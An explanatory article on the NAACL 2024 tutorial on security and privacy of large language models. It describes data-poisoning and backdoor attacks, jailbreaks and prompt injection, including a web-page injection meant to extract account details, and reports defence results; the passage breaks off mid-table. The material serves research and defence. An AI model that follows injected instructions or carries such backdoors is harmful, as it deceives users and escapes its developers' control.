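# The NAACL 2024 tutorial on security and privacy issues of large language models

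## What the tutorial covered and how to use its materials

"Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models" was a half-day tutorial held in Mexico City on 16 June 2024. It was part of that year's conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), one of the main conferences on language processing by computer. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and generates text this way. The tutorial covered how someone can corrupt such a model, use it for harm, extract private data from it or copy it, and the defences researchers had proposed by mid-2024.

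In the paper accompanying the tutorial, *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trace many security and privacy problems to memorisation. A model large enough to absorb vast amounts of text will also absorb harmful examples planted by attackers and personal records that nobody meant to publish. Wide use also makes it hard for developers to check whether others comply with a model's licence, and for journal editors to tell whether a machine wrote a peer review.

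### The stages of an LLM's life

The tutorial sorts threats by the stage at which they arise. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer collects a corpus, largely from the web, and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well. A pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People rank several responses to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the LLM towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

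Finally, the developer deploys the model, often as a service. The weights stay on the company's servers, and customers send and receive text through a programming interface (API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data.

Different people can attack the model at each stage. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into the pretraining corpus. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a survey that grew partly out of the tutorial, points out that instruction tuning and RLHF rely heavily on crowdsourced data and human feedback, which developers do not fully control. After deployment, the possible attackers include every user and anyone who writes documents the model reads while answering.

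A company that buys API access to a model cannot inspect its training data or retrain its weights, even when the fault lies there. For that reason, Chen and colleagues place some defences against poisoned training data under "test time", the period when a finished model answers queries. The division between the tutorial's first two parts therefore depends on what the defender can access as well as when the attack happened.

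### Attack success rate

Results in those two parts usually come as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which an attack gets the output it aims at:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

What counts as an attempt depends on the attack. A backdoor is a learned link from a rare input feature, the trigger, to an output that the attacker chose, so each test input containing the trigger is an attempt. In *On the Mitigation of Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a later talk on the subject of the tutorial's first part, Chen cites an experiment on hate-speech classification in which the strongest of five attacks reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs, called benign accuracy, stayed at about 92%. Benign accuracy matters as much as the ASR because it indicates whether the model's owner would notice anything wrong. It is also needed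 to judge defences, since a defence could reduce the ASR to zero by making the model useless.

Detectors need other measures because they classify inputs or whole models as clean or compromised. Liu and colleagues give the false rejection rate (the share of clean items the detector flags) and the false acceptance rate (the share of compromised items it misses).

Jailbreaks are inputs that make a safety-trained model give content it has learned to refuse, and their measured success rate depends on how success is defined. In *Test-time Threats to LLMs*, Xiao (2024) reports one set of results based on searching each answer for stock refusal phrases. An answer without such a phrase counts as a success for the attacker, even if it is confused or useless. Xiao also reports a separate harmfulness score from OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside these results. Jailbreak rates from different papers are comparable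 only if success was judged the same way, which is often not the case.

### The programme

| Part | Subject | Presenter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction | Muhao Chen, University of California, Davis | 20 |
| I | Training-time threats | Muhao Chen | 35 |
| II | Test-time threats | Chaowei Xiao, University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA | 35 |
| III | Privacy risks | Huan Sun, Ohio State University | 35 |
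| IV | Copyright | Lei Li, Carnegie Mellon University | 35 |
| V | Future directions | Leon Derczynski, IT University of Copenhagen and University of Washington | 30 |

The lengths in minutes come from the paper, and the names beside Parts I to V come from a slide in Chen's later talk. Two other authors, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Fei Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, have no part on that slide. The conference programme, NAACL's *Tutorials* (2024), lists Anandkumar as a presenter and omits Wang. It schedules the session from 9:00 to 12:30, which is 20 minutes longer than the planned talks. The coffee break fell between Parts II and III.

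Part I covered data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in training data, and the backdoors that result. Part II covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, which attacks a model through instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. After the break, Sun explained how models leak training data and how to limit the leaks, and Li discussed copyrighted books in training data and watermarks that expose a copied model.

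Derczynski's part dealt with what the field had not solved. Chen and colleagues list four problems for it, with barely a clause on each:

- **Confidential data during server-side adaptation.** A hospital that wants a provider to fine-tune a model on its records would ordinarily have to hand those records over.
- **Defences that explain themselves.** An operator whose filter blocks a request without giving a reason cannot easily tell a caught attack from a false alarm.
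- **Private information that a model has already learned.** The paper points here to unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without starting the training again.
- **Documentation of risks.** People who deploy a model need a record of its weaknesses in security, privacy and copyright. The paper cites the "risk cards" that Derczynski and others proposed in 2023.

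### The materials, and an order for reading them

The paper is on pages 8 to 18 of the volume of tutorial abstracts edited by the conference's tutorial chairs, Zhang, Schneider and Chaturvedi (2024). Fewer than five of its eleven pages are prose, and most of the rest is bibliography. It began as a proposal and still reads like one in places, such as where it lists the presenters' preferred conferences and gives an expected audience of around 300. Its outline is therefore a plan, and the slides are better evidence of what the audience saw. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) keep a web page for the tutorial, which repeats the outline and lists a handout for every part.

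A newcomer does best to start with the outline, which is about two pages long, and then read Chen's (2024) 20 introductory slides, *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of LLMs*, which preview Parts I to IV with a picture or two for each. The privacy deck, Sun's (2024) *Handling Privacy Risks of LLMs*, is a good next step. Sun defines the main terms and states that the deck covers only generative models and a selection of work from 2022 to 2024. The copyright deck, Li's (2024) *Safeguarding LLM Copyright*, is the shortest of the three specialist decks at 33 slides and covers only two problems.

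Xiao's 61 slides are best left until later. They move quickly, require some knowledge of optimisation, and reproduce working attack prompts, so they are a poor handout for a general class. They also describe two projects as due for release soon, so the published versions are worth looking for.

The paper's outline is the starting point for Part I, and Chen's later talk adds detail in 50 slides on poisoning, defence and detection. Readers can't tell from the talk exactly what Chen presented in Mexico City. Liu and colleagues, including Chen, Xiao and Wang, cover the same material in continuous prose, which is easier to follow than the outline or the slides. The source for Part V is the paper's list of four problems.

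The paper's appendix recommends eleven works as preparation. Four are about backdoors and other attacks through training data, instructions or examples; three are about privacy; two are about watermarks; and two are about the failures and risks of deployed models. Seven of the eleven were co-written by at least one of the tutorial's presenters or authors. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 60% of the work covered comes from other researchers. That may well be true of the long bibliography, but the presenters' own work takes a larger share of the shorter selections. Li co-wrote three of the six works in the copyright deck's reference list, and most of the methods that Xiao explains at length come from Xiao's own group. Many of the success figures on the slides are the inventors' own measurements, so independent tests would help a reader choose a defence.

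### Where the plan and the slides differ

The largest gap between the outline and the slides is in Part II. The outline lists four kinds of test-time defence: estimating how robust a prompt is, adding clean worked examples to the prompt (demonstration-based defence), role-playing prompts, and ensemble debiasing, which trains a second model to capture suspicious shortcuts in the data. The slides mostly cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, with defences for each, and include neither demonstration-based defence nor ensemble debiasing. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues describe using clean demonstrations, and Chen explains ensemble debiasing in detail as a training-time defence.

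The Part III slides cover more than the outline, which lists two families of privacy methods: cleaning the data and training with formal privacy guarantees. Sun adds a third, protection when the model answers, and mentions unlearning and federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners). These additions are mostly lists of titles, so they are little more than pointers.

Li's deck opens with how to tell whether a model has trained on a copyrighted text, a topic missing from the outline for Part IV. One of Li's two methods for this appears in the paper, but under privacy, as a form of membership inference (deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data). The technical question is the same in both places, but the complainant is an author whose book went into the corpus rather than a person whose records leaked. Readers searching for this subject can find material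 in both the privacy part and Part IV.

The paper's abstract includes the question of how to make policies against improper use of generated text, but the outline has no separate part on it, and the five research questions in Chen's opening slides no longer mention policy. Li also sets aside the question of whether copyright law protects what a model writes, as a legal matter that varies between countries.

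The tutorial's materials contain some errors that don't affect the science but make it safer to search for references by title than by number, author or venue. The tutorial paper gives the same preprint number to two different works, Huang and colleagues on unlearning and Mo and colleagues on defensive demonstrations. ONION, a well-known backdoor detector, is listed as an ACL paper in the reading list and an EMNLP paper in the bibliography. The watermarking paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues is listed under ICML in the tutorial paper and NeurIPS in the introductory slides. Chen's talk cites a defence by Qin Liu as "Qin et al.", but the tutorial paper lists it under Liu. The tutorial paper also introduces the tutorial as one on "indirectly supervised NLP", apparently a leftover from a 2023 tutorial of that name in which Chen took part.

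### Earlier and later tutorials

Chen and colleagues say that no tutorial at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had covered the topic well in the previous four years. The closest one they name, a 2023 privacy tutorial at EACL, the association's European meeting, dealt with earlier models and did not cover security.

That leaves out a closer predecessor, *Security Challenges in Natural Language Processing Models* (Xu and He, 2023), which was taught on 6 December 2023 in Singapore at EMNLP, a sister conference of NAACL. It covered backdoor attacks, private data leakage and imitation attacks, in which an attacker copies a model by training another on its answers. Its three sessions match the subjects of Parts I, III and IV fairly closely.

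Timing may explain the omission. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), proposals for the joint 2024 tutorial round were due on 1 September, three months before the Singapore session. But the published paper cites work from as late as April 2024, so there was time to correct the comparison. The claim holds up better if limited to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which do not appear among the subjects that Xu and He announced but had their own part in the NAACL tutorial.

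Newer materials soon followed the tutorial. In August 2024, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) extended the treatment of attacks to models that also take in images or other media and to larger systems built around LLMs. Derczynski returned to the subject with Rebedea and colleagues (2025) in *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, a three-hour ACL tutorial on controls around deployed applications. Data poisoning shares a 25-minute slot with two other topics in its schedule. *LLMs and Copyright Risks* (Zhang, Xu and Zhao, 2025) starts with the copyright law that Li had set aside and then covers technical remedies. Emory University's *Data Privacy in the Age of AI and LLMs* includes case studies from healthcare. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the report of a November 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany,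 gives a newer overview of the whole field.

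## Keeping poisoned data and backdoors out of a model

Most backdoors enter a model through its training data. Chen defines the attack formally. Let D be a training set of N pairs (x, y), each an input with its output. The attacker controls a small subset D* of n pairs. Every input x* in D* contains a rare trigger a*, and every output y* is one that the attacker chose. Training on D then produces a model in which

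P(y* | a*) ≫ E[P(Y | X)]

The left side is the probability of the chosen output when the trigger is present. The right side is the average probability the model gives to outputs on inputs in general. A film-review classifier with this kind of backdoor might label any review containing the trigger as positive, even a scathing one.

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which Chen calls simplicity bias. Judging a review takes some grasp of negation and tone, but the trigger is a single feature that predicts the label every time, so the model learns the backdoor easily. The model's owner is unlikely to notice, because the poisoned examples are few and ordinary test inputs almost never contain the trigger. Chen says that poisoning under 1% of the training data usually gives an attack success rate above 90%, although the same talk gives 1–10% as the typical requirement for less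 conspicuous triggers.

Researchers mostly test four kinds of trigger. Token triggers are rare words, and sentence triggers are fixed phrases inserted into a text. Syntactic triggers are unusual sentence structures, and stylistic triggers are particular styles of writing. Attackers produce these last two by paraphrasing, so no particular word reveals them. Developers can also use the backdoor mechanism for safety, as in BackdoorAlign, which links a secret prompt to safe answers.

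### Poisoned instructions and preference rankings

Older attacks altered the texts that a classifier learned from. Instruction tuning gives an attacker another target. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instructions attached to a small share of the training examples, sometimes as little as 1%, and left the texts and their correct labels alone. They tested this mainly on FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-following models. Their strongest method of writing poisoned instructions produced the 94.5% success rate on hate speech that Chen's talk cites, against 36–71% for five attacks that altered the texts. (For those five, Chen's chart stops at 65% because it shows the syntactic attack under the name of BITE, another attack, which reached 71%.)

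The comparison put the older attacks at a disadvantage because it barred changing labels, which many of them normally do. Under Xu and colleagues' rules, a rare-token attack on film reviews succeeded only 5% of the time. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change labels and poisoned 5% of the data, and the same kind of attack succeeded 98% of the time on a different model. Poisoned instructions are therefore most worrying where an attacker wants every label to look right to a human inspector.

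The backdoors also survive further training. When Xu and colleagues trained their poisoned models on other tasks, the attack's success rate stayed between 74% and 100%. A company that downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on its own data could easily end up with a product that still has the backdoor.

In RLHF, the attacker can be one of the people ranking responses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, reversed 5% of the rankings in a safety dataset and used the result to train LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to make answers longer, which costs money when providers charge by the token. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. In the paper's main results, harmful answers rose by about a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%, whereas Chen's talk credits the attack with "> 7 times more harmful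 generation".

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole preference dataset and choose which rankings to reverse. Reversing randomly chosen candidates worked less well. It made 57.1% of answers longer, and 13.7% of answers were harmful, which would make the tampering easier to spot. A version tied to a trigger was not very selective, lengthening 70% of answers with the trigger and 54% without it.

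They also tried a simple defence, discarding the 5% of training examples with the highest loss (those the reward model fitted worst). The share of longer answers fell only to 65.3%, and harmful answers rose to 12.0%. A reversed ranking looks much like an honest disagreement between annotators, so such a filter probably discards useful judgements along with the poisoned ones.

### Filtering the training data

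Chen and colleagues group defences by whether they apply during data preparation, training or inference. A developer who controls the data can try to remove poisoned examples before training.

ONION looks for words that do not fit. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and scores each word by how far perplexity drops without it:

suspicion(w) = perplexity(sentence) − perplexity(sentence without w)

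A rare token in an ordinary sentence gets a high score, and the defender deletes it. The test needs only a general language model such as GPT-2 and no access to the poisoned model. However, it works only when the trigger breaks the flow of the text, so it misses triggers that are fluent sentences or unusual grammatical structures.

RAP tests the model's response instead. The defender adds a fixed, small change to an input and measures how far the probability of a chosen label moves. It moves a lot on a clean input but barely on a poisoned one, because the trigger still determines the output. RAP can catch triggers that are whole sentences as well as single words, but it requires a model that has already learned the backdoor. Using it to clean a training set therefore means training once, filtering the data and training again.

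Liu and colleagues compared both methods on a dataset of offensive tweets, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Rare token | Fixed sentence | Syntax | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| ONION | 26.5 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| RAP | 18.3 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
| Model trained on clean data | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

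The last row is above zero because even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. RAP did much worse on news topics, where the three single triggers still succeeded 53%, 87% and 96% of the time. Both methods also reduced accuracy on clean tweets, from about 83% to between 73% and 79%. ONION does little against poisoned instructions. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of their strongest attack by less than four percentage points on every task.

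Attribution methods identify the words that contributed most to an output. In the version Chen presents, a pretrained model first flags suspicious inputs. The defender then scores the words in each flagged input and masks those above a threshold. This is efficient and lets the defender see which words caused the alarm, but Chen warns that it may miss syntactic and stylistic triggers, which are spread across the whole text. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a statistical variant that partly addresses this weakness. It calculates how strongly each feature of the training texts, including syntax, correlates with a label, and flags correlations too strong to be natural.

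### Training around the poison

Product of experts avoids the search for poisoned examples. The defender trains two models together on the poisoned data: the main model and a much smaller one, for instance just the first few layers of the same network. The small model has too little capacity to learn the task well but enough to learn a shortcut. For each label, the main model gives a probability p and the small model a probability b. Training combines them:

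p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label, and the softmax divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1. The training loss depends on this combined probability, p̂. After training, the defender discards the small model and deploys only the main one.

This works because the main model learns little from an example whose label the small model already predicts confidently. The gradient determines how strongly an example changes the main model, and its size with respect to the main model's score for the example's label is 1 − p̂. Suppose a poisoned example has two possible labels and the main model is undecided, with p = 0.5 for each. If the small model has learned the shortcut and gives the poisoned label b = 0.95, the two products are 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so p̂ = 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95 and the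 gradient has a size of 0.05. If the small model were undecided too, p̂ would be 0.5 and the gradient 0.5, ten times as large.

On a clean example with no shortcut, the small model gives the labels roughly equal probabilities, and the main model learns as usual. An example that contradicts the shortcut has more influence than usual. If b is 0.05 for the correct label, the gradient rises to 0.95. The full method also multiplies log b by a coefficient that the defender has to tune, which the calculation here sets to 1.

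Liu and colleagues add two things to this scheme. First, they tried four techniques for learning from "noisy" data, because attackers often change labels and so leave many wrong answers in the data. One technique, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and penalises disagreement between the results. Their second addition helps with tuning when the defender has no data known to be clean. If the small model is confident about a training example and the main model is not, the example is probably poisoned, so the defender can use such examples as a makeshift test set.

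On the offensive tweets, this denoised product of experts with R-Drop reduced attack success to between 5% and 8% in every column of the table above, about the same as for a model trained on clean data. It did not reduce accuracy. Results on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were similar, with every success rate below 10%.

Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) later reimplemented the method in *Two Heads are Better than One* and tested it on film reviews with a syntactic trigger. The attack succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% in the original paper, which used the same type of model and the same share of poison. Qin Liu and Muhao Chen worked on both papers. Since results differed this much even between overlapping teams, other developers should test the defence on their own data before relying on it.

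Graf and colleagues proposed a nested version for attackers who use several kinds of trigger at once. It replaces the one small model with four, and a further component, the gate, decides how much weight each gets on a given input. They poisoned 30% of each dataset with a mixture of token, sentence, syntactic and stylistic triggers and measured these attack success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | Question types |
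|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| CUBE | 82.6 | 9.6 | 88.9 |
| Denoised product of experts | 53.7 | 51.1 | 85.2 |
| Nested version | 44.7 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Nested version without R-Drop | 43.2 | 29.1 | 17.2 |
| Model trained on clean data | 16.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

CUBE is a filter that groups training examples by their representations inside the model and removes suspicious groups. It beat every version of product of experts by a wide margin on the tweets but hardly worked on the other two tasks.

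Chen's talk shows results only for the tweets, and its chart differs from the paper. The chart gives the share of poisoned data as 20% and the attack's success rate as 69% against CUBE and 29.1% against the nested version. In the paper, 29.1% is the result for the nested version without R-Drop. That version is less attractive than the figure suggests, because removing R-Drop lowered accuracy on clean tweets from 83.8% to 80.8%, and on the question task from 97.0% to 84.6%.

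The nested version also assumes the defender can guess what kinds of trigger to expect. Graf and colleagues first trained each small model to recognise one kind, using triggers they had made. Without this step, the attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 70.2% on the question task but fell on the tweets.

Even a 29% attack success rate would be a poor result for anyone defending a moderation system, because an attacker whose post the system blocks can reword it and try again. If attempts succeeded independently 29% of the time, five attempts would give an 82% chance of at least one success. At 43.6%, the chance would be 94%. Real attempts are not independent, but that may help the attacker, who can reuse whatever worked before.

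The average could also hide an intact backdoor. Stylistic triggers made up a third of the poisoned test inputs, so if that backdoor worked nearly every time and the others never did, the overall success rate would be about a third. A defender therefore needs separate results for each kind of trigger. Graf and colleagues raise a related concern that, during tuning, small models that learn only one kind of trigger can make the defence look better than it is.

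### Defending a finished model

Product of experts is only available to whoever trains the model. A user who has downloaded the weights can still inspect them. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes three approaches:

- The defender looks for irregularities in the weights. In some poisoned classifiers, the final-layer weights for the attacker's label stand out from the rest.
- The defender trains a second classifier on examples of clean and poisoned models.
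- The defender searches for a string that makes clean inputs change label, and so reconstructs the trigger.

All three suit a classifier with a fixed set of labels better than a chatbot, because someone attacking a chatbot might want anything from biased opinions to malicious code. The survey also describes merging, in which the defender mixes the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model from the same family. This needs little or no extra training, but the defender must have such a clean model.

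A customer with only API access can screen inputs with ONION, which doesn't use the model itself. RAP needs the model's output probabilities, so it works only where the provider supplies them. The customer can also add defensive demonstrations. To do this, the customer keeps a pool of examples known to be clean, picks some that match the task, and places them with their correct answers before each query. These examples show the model the right behaviour and can outweigh the trigger.

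Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using two demonstrations for each possible label. Attack success fell from 96.5% to 48.6% on film reviews, from 83.3% to 64.3% on hate speech and from 84.4% to 33.6% on emotions in tweets. These reductions are worthwhile for a defence that requires no access to the model's weights, but at least a third of attacks still succeeded on each task.

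The chat version of the same model, which had gone through RLHF, was harder to poison, with success rates between 46% and 76%. With demonstrations added, these fell to between 10% and 42%. Xu and colleagues suggest that RLHF may mitigate backdoors. But they poisoned the model *after* RLHF, so their experiment does not show whether RLHF would remove an existing backdoor. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites 2024 work in which a backdoor survived later fine-tuning, alignment and adversarial training.

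### How realistic the laboratory tests are

The defence experiments above used small datasets with a large share of the examples poisoned. At a rate of 30%, over 4,000 tweets in a set of about 14,000 are poisoned. An attacker could not plausibly control 30% of a corpus taken from the web.

In the tutorial's introductory slides, Chen reports that poisoning under 0.01% of "million-scale corpora" for $60 led to a backdoor that worked more than 60% of the time. Chen credits this to Carlini and colleagues' *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, but names neither the model nor the task behind the 60%. The later talk cites the same work for a narrower point, that an attacker could realistically poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. The $60 figure concerns whether an attacker can insert that much poison, not whether a model then learns a backdoor from it. Two of the three datasets the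 talk names, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, consist of images with captions, so a result on them would not necessarily carry over to a language model.

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing et al., 2025) argues that researchers have overstated how easy poisoning is. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and they remove unsafe and low-quality text before training. Instruction and preference data usually come from people working under the developer's supervision. An attacker who poisons one stage has no control over the next, and later training may dilute the effect.

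These are good reasons to doubt an experiment that simply gives the attacker access to the data, but weaker reasons to feel reassured. A quality filter is not especially likely to remove a fluent, harmless-looking page, and He and colleagues themselves name web crawling as a route that a practical attack could exploit. The backdoors that survived later training also count against their argument about dilution.

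Even 0.01% of 400 million examples is 40,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. If so, a developer cannot rely on a larger training set to dilute the poisoned documents, and has more text to check for them.

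This changes what a filter has to achieve, because one that removed 99% of 40,000 poisoned documents would still leave 400, which might be enough for a backdoor. Defences that work during training may work less well when poison is rare. When Graf and colleagues doubled the amount of poison in one experiment, their defence worked slightly better, which they attribute to the small models having a stronger shortcut to learn. At the much lower rates an attacker could manage on the web, the small models might fail to learn the shortcut while a large main model still memorised it. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists defence at web scale, with far lower poison rates, as an unsolved problem.

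## Protecting a deployed model from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Part II of the tutorial covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, both of which can make a deployed model misbehave. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party who wrote part of what the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. On one of Xiao's slides, an employer asks a model whether a job applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool. The applicant wrote the CV that the model reads, so they could influence the answer.

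A jailbreak asks for something harmful, so the defender can judge the content of the request or the answer. An injected instruction may look innocent because it asks for ordinary work, such as sending an email or opening a file, but the user never requested it. Many defences against prompt injection therefore try to track where each piece of text came from.

### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

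Xiao treats jailbreaks as a form of adversarial example, an idea that researchers studied first in image recognition. Someone changes a picture of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat, but a classifier labels it a dog. If g is the classifier, x the picture, y the correct label and L the classifier's error, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(g(x + δ), y), with δ small enough that a person would not be misled

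Like an attack on a classifier, a jailbreak changes only the input and leaves the model's weights fixed. Xiao points out three differences. A chatbot has no single wrong label, since many answers would count as harmful. The altered text must still make sense. And text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change it by tiny amounts, as they could the brightness of a pixel.

The comparison also changed how researchers test models. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, which Xiao considers too slow for thorough testing. If a jailbreak is the solution to an optimisation problem, a program can search for it, and a developer can repeat the search on every new version of a model. Success rates in 2024 varied widely. On Xiao's slides, one automated method succeeded 12.4% of the time against Claude 2 and 83.4% against GPT-4 Turbo. Their developers have since replaced both models.

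### Filtering prompts and training on attacks

The early automated searches produced garbled text, which a defender can detect by its perplexity. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if a language model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/5,000. The defender sets a threshold and rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above it. This filter scores the whole prompt, whereas ONION, the backdoor detector, uses perplexity to find a single odd word.

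Xiao cites tests by Neel Jain and colleagues in which the filter reduced the success of a garbled attack to zero. The filter also takes little compute, since it needs only a small language model, and it requires no change to the protected model. But it can miss fluent jailbreaks. Hand-written ones have always been fluent, and newer automated searches produce fluent text too. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because a fluent jailbreak may be no more improbable than an ordinary request. It would also reject more legitimate prompts, such as those containing source code or many typing errors.

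In adversarial training, the developer finds inputs that defeat the model, pairs each with a safe response and trains the model on the pairs. Ideally, this solves a problem with two levels:

min over the weights of [max over attacks of the model's error]

The developer can only approximate the inner part, so the model learns to resist the attacks that the search happened to find. Xiao's one slide on the approach lists three papers and no results. The methods in two of the papers adjust a protective prompt that the provider adds to each request, which takes much less computation than changing the model's weights.

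### Keeping a model safe when customers fine-tune it

Customers who fine-tune a model can undo its safety training. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, compromised a GPT model. Xiao adds that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety, so a customer might do this by accident.

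The obvious remedy is to mix some safety examples, which are harmful questions with safe answers, into the customer's data. A few such examples give only partial protection. Wang and colleagues' method, BackdoorAlign, makes better use of them by borrowing the mechanism of a backdoor:

1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, which customers never see.
2. The provider prepares 11 safety examples, one for each of 11 categories of harm.
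3. The provider puts the secret prompt at the start of each safety example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged.
4. The provider fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
5. When the model is in use, the provider adds the secret prompt in front of every query.

If s is the ordinary system prompt (the provider's or customer's standing instructions), u the user's question, a the answer and k the secret prompt, the fine-tuning minimises

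−Σ log P(a | s, u) − Σ log P(a | k + s, u)

The first sum is over the customer's data, and the second is over the safety examples. Any harmful examples from the customer lack the secret prompt k, so the model learns to associate k with safe answers. The secret prompt is the trigger, and a safe response is the output the provider chose.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and then asked them harmful questions. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase.

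| Model and defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before harmful fine-tuning | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| After it, with no defence | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9 | 60.0 |
| With BackdoorAlign | 3.6 | 14.9 |

Further tests on the Llama model support the explanation. When the provider left out the secret prompt at inference, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the secret prompt to a model trained on ordinary safety examples made almost no difference. Readable secret prompts of the kind a customer might guess worked less well than random tokens, with attack success rates of 7–8%.

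A more realistic test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 legitimate ones. On dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 72.0% without a defence, 22.5% with ordinary safety examples and 10.5% with BackdoorAlign. The model's score on the summaries fell only from 0.48 to 0.46. But BackdoorAlign does not repair other damage from bad training data. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions fell from 82% to 70% after the harmful fine-tuning and was 69% with the defence.

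The method assumes that the provider controls both fine-tuning and deployment. It does not protect a model whose weights are public, because the user can leave out the secret prompt. The provider must also keep the prompt secret, since a customer who learned it could include it in harmful training examples and break the association. The prompt adds 150 tokens to each query.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

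Defenders can act against prompt injection during training, while the model answers a query, or in the design of the software around it. Xiao's examples of the training approach are StruQ and the instruction hierarchy. StruQ puts the user's instructions and the outside data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions. The instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. Both methods train the model on examples of conflicting instructions with the correct response to each.

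Xiao lists three drawbacks: training is very expensive, it covers only attacks the developer has defined in advance, and it makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. The expense matters less to a provider, which can spread it over all its customers, than to a small company that builds an application on someone else's model. Such a company often has no access to the weights anyway.

Training also gives no guarantee. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) argue that defences inside a model are extremely hard to analyse formally, may not carry over to other models and are probably vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat them. But their argument leaves out that once a provider has trained a model, every application built on it benefits without further work by the application's developers.

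### Sorting answers at inference

An application developer can instead change the prompt. The simplest version labels the user's instruction and the outside text, and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the outside text. Xiao says this fails because an attacker can imitate the labels, and because even with secret labels the model may follow an injected instruction, since it has learned to follow instructions.

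*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer every instruction it finds and sort the answers, so that ordinary software can discard those the user did not ask for. For each query, the application uses a cryptographic hash function to generate five secret tags, which mark the user's instruction, the outside text, the model's reasoning, the authorised answer and any unauthorised answers.

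Xiao's example is a user who asks for the day's weather in New York. The application retrieves a web page with the forecast, 74 °F and partly sunny. Someone has added an instruction to the page to make the model offer the user a gift card and ask for account details. FATH handles the query as follows:

1. The application puts the question between one pair of tags and the web page between another.
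2. The model reasons, under the third tag, that the user asked only about the weather.
3. It writes the forecast under the tag for authorised answers and the gift-card offer under the tag for unauthorised ones.
4. A rule-based parser extracts the text under the authorised tag and discards everything else.

The user sees only the forecast. The tags change with every query, so an attacker cannot prepare a page with the right ones. But the parser does not check the meaning of the text, so if the model puts the gift-card offer under the authorised tag, the user will see it.

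The results below show how often that happens when the attacker knows how the defence works. "Sandwich" is a simple alternative that repeats the user's instruction after the outside text. The ranges cover three kinds of injected task. The quality scores are GPT-3.5's ratings, from 1 to 10, of answers given without an attack.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B: attack success | Llama 3 8B: quality | GPT-3.5: attack success | GPT-3.5: quality |
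|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–98% | 8.31 | 61–84% | 7.94 |
| Sandwich | 33–39% | 8.19 | 47–66% | 7.95 |
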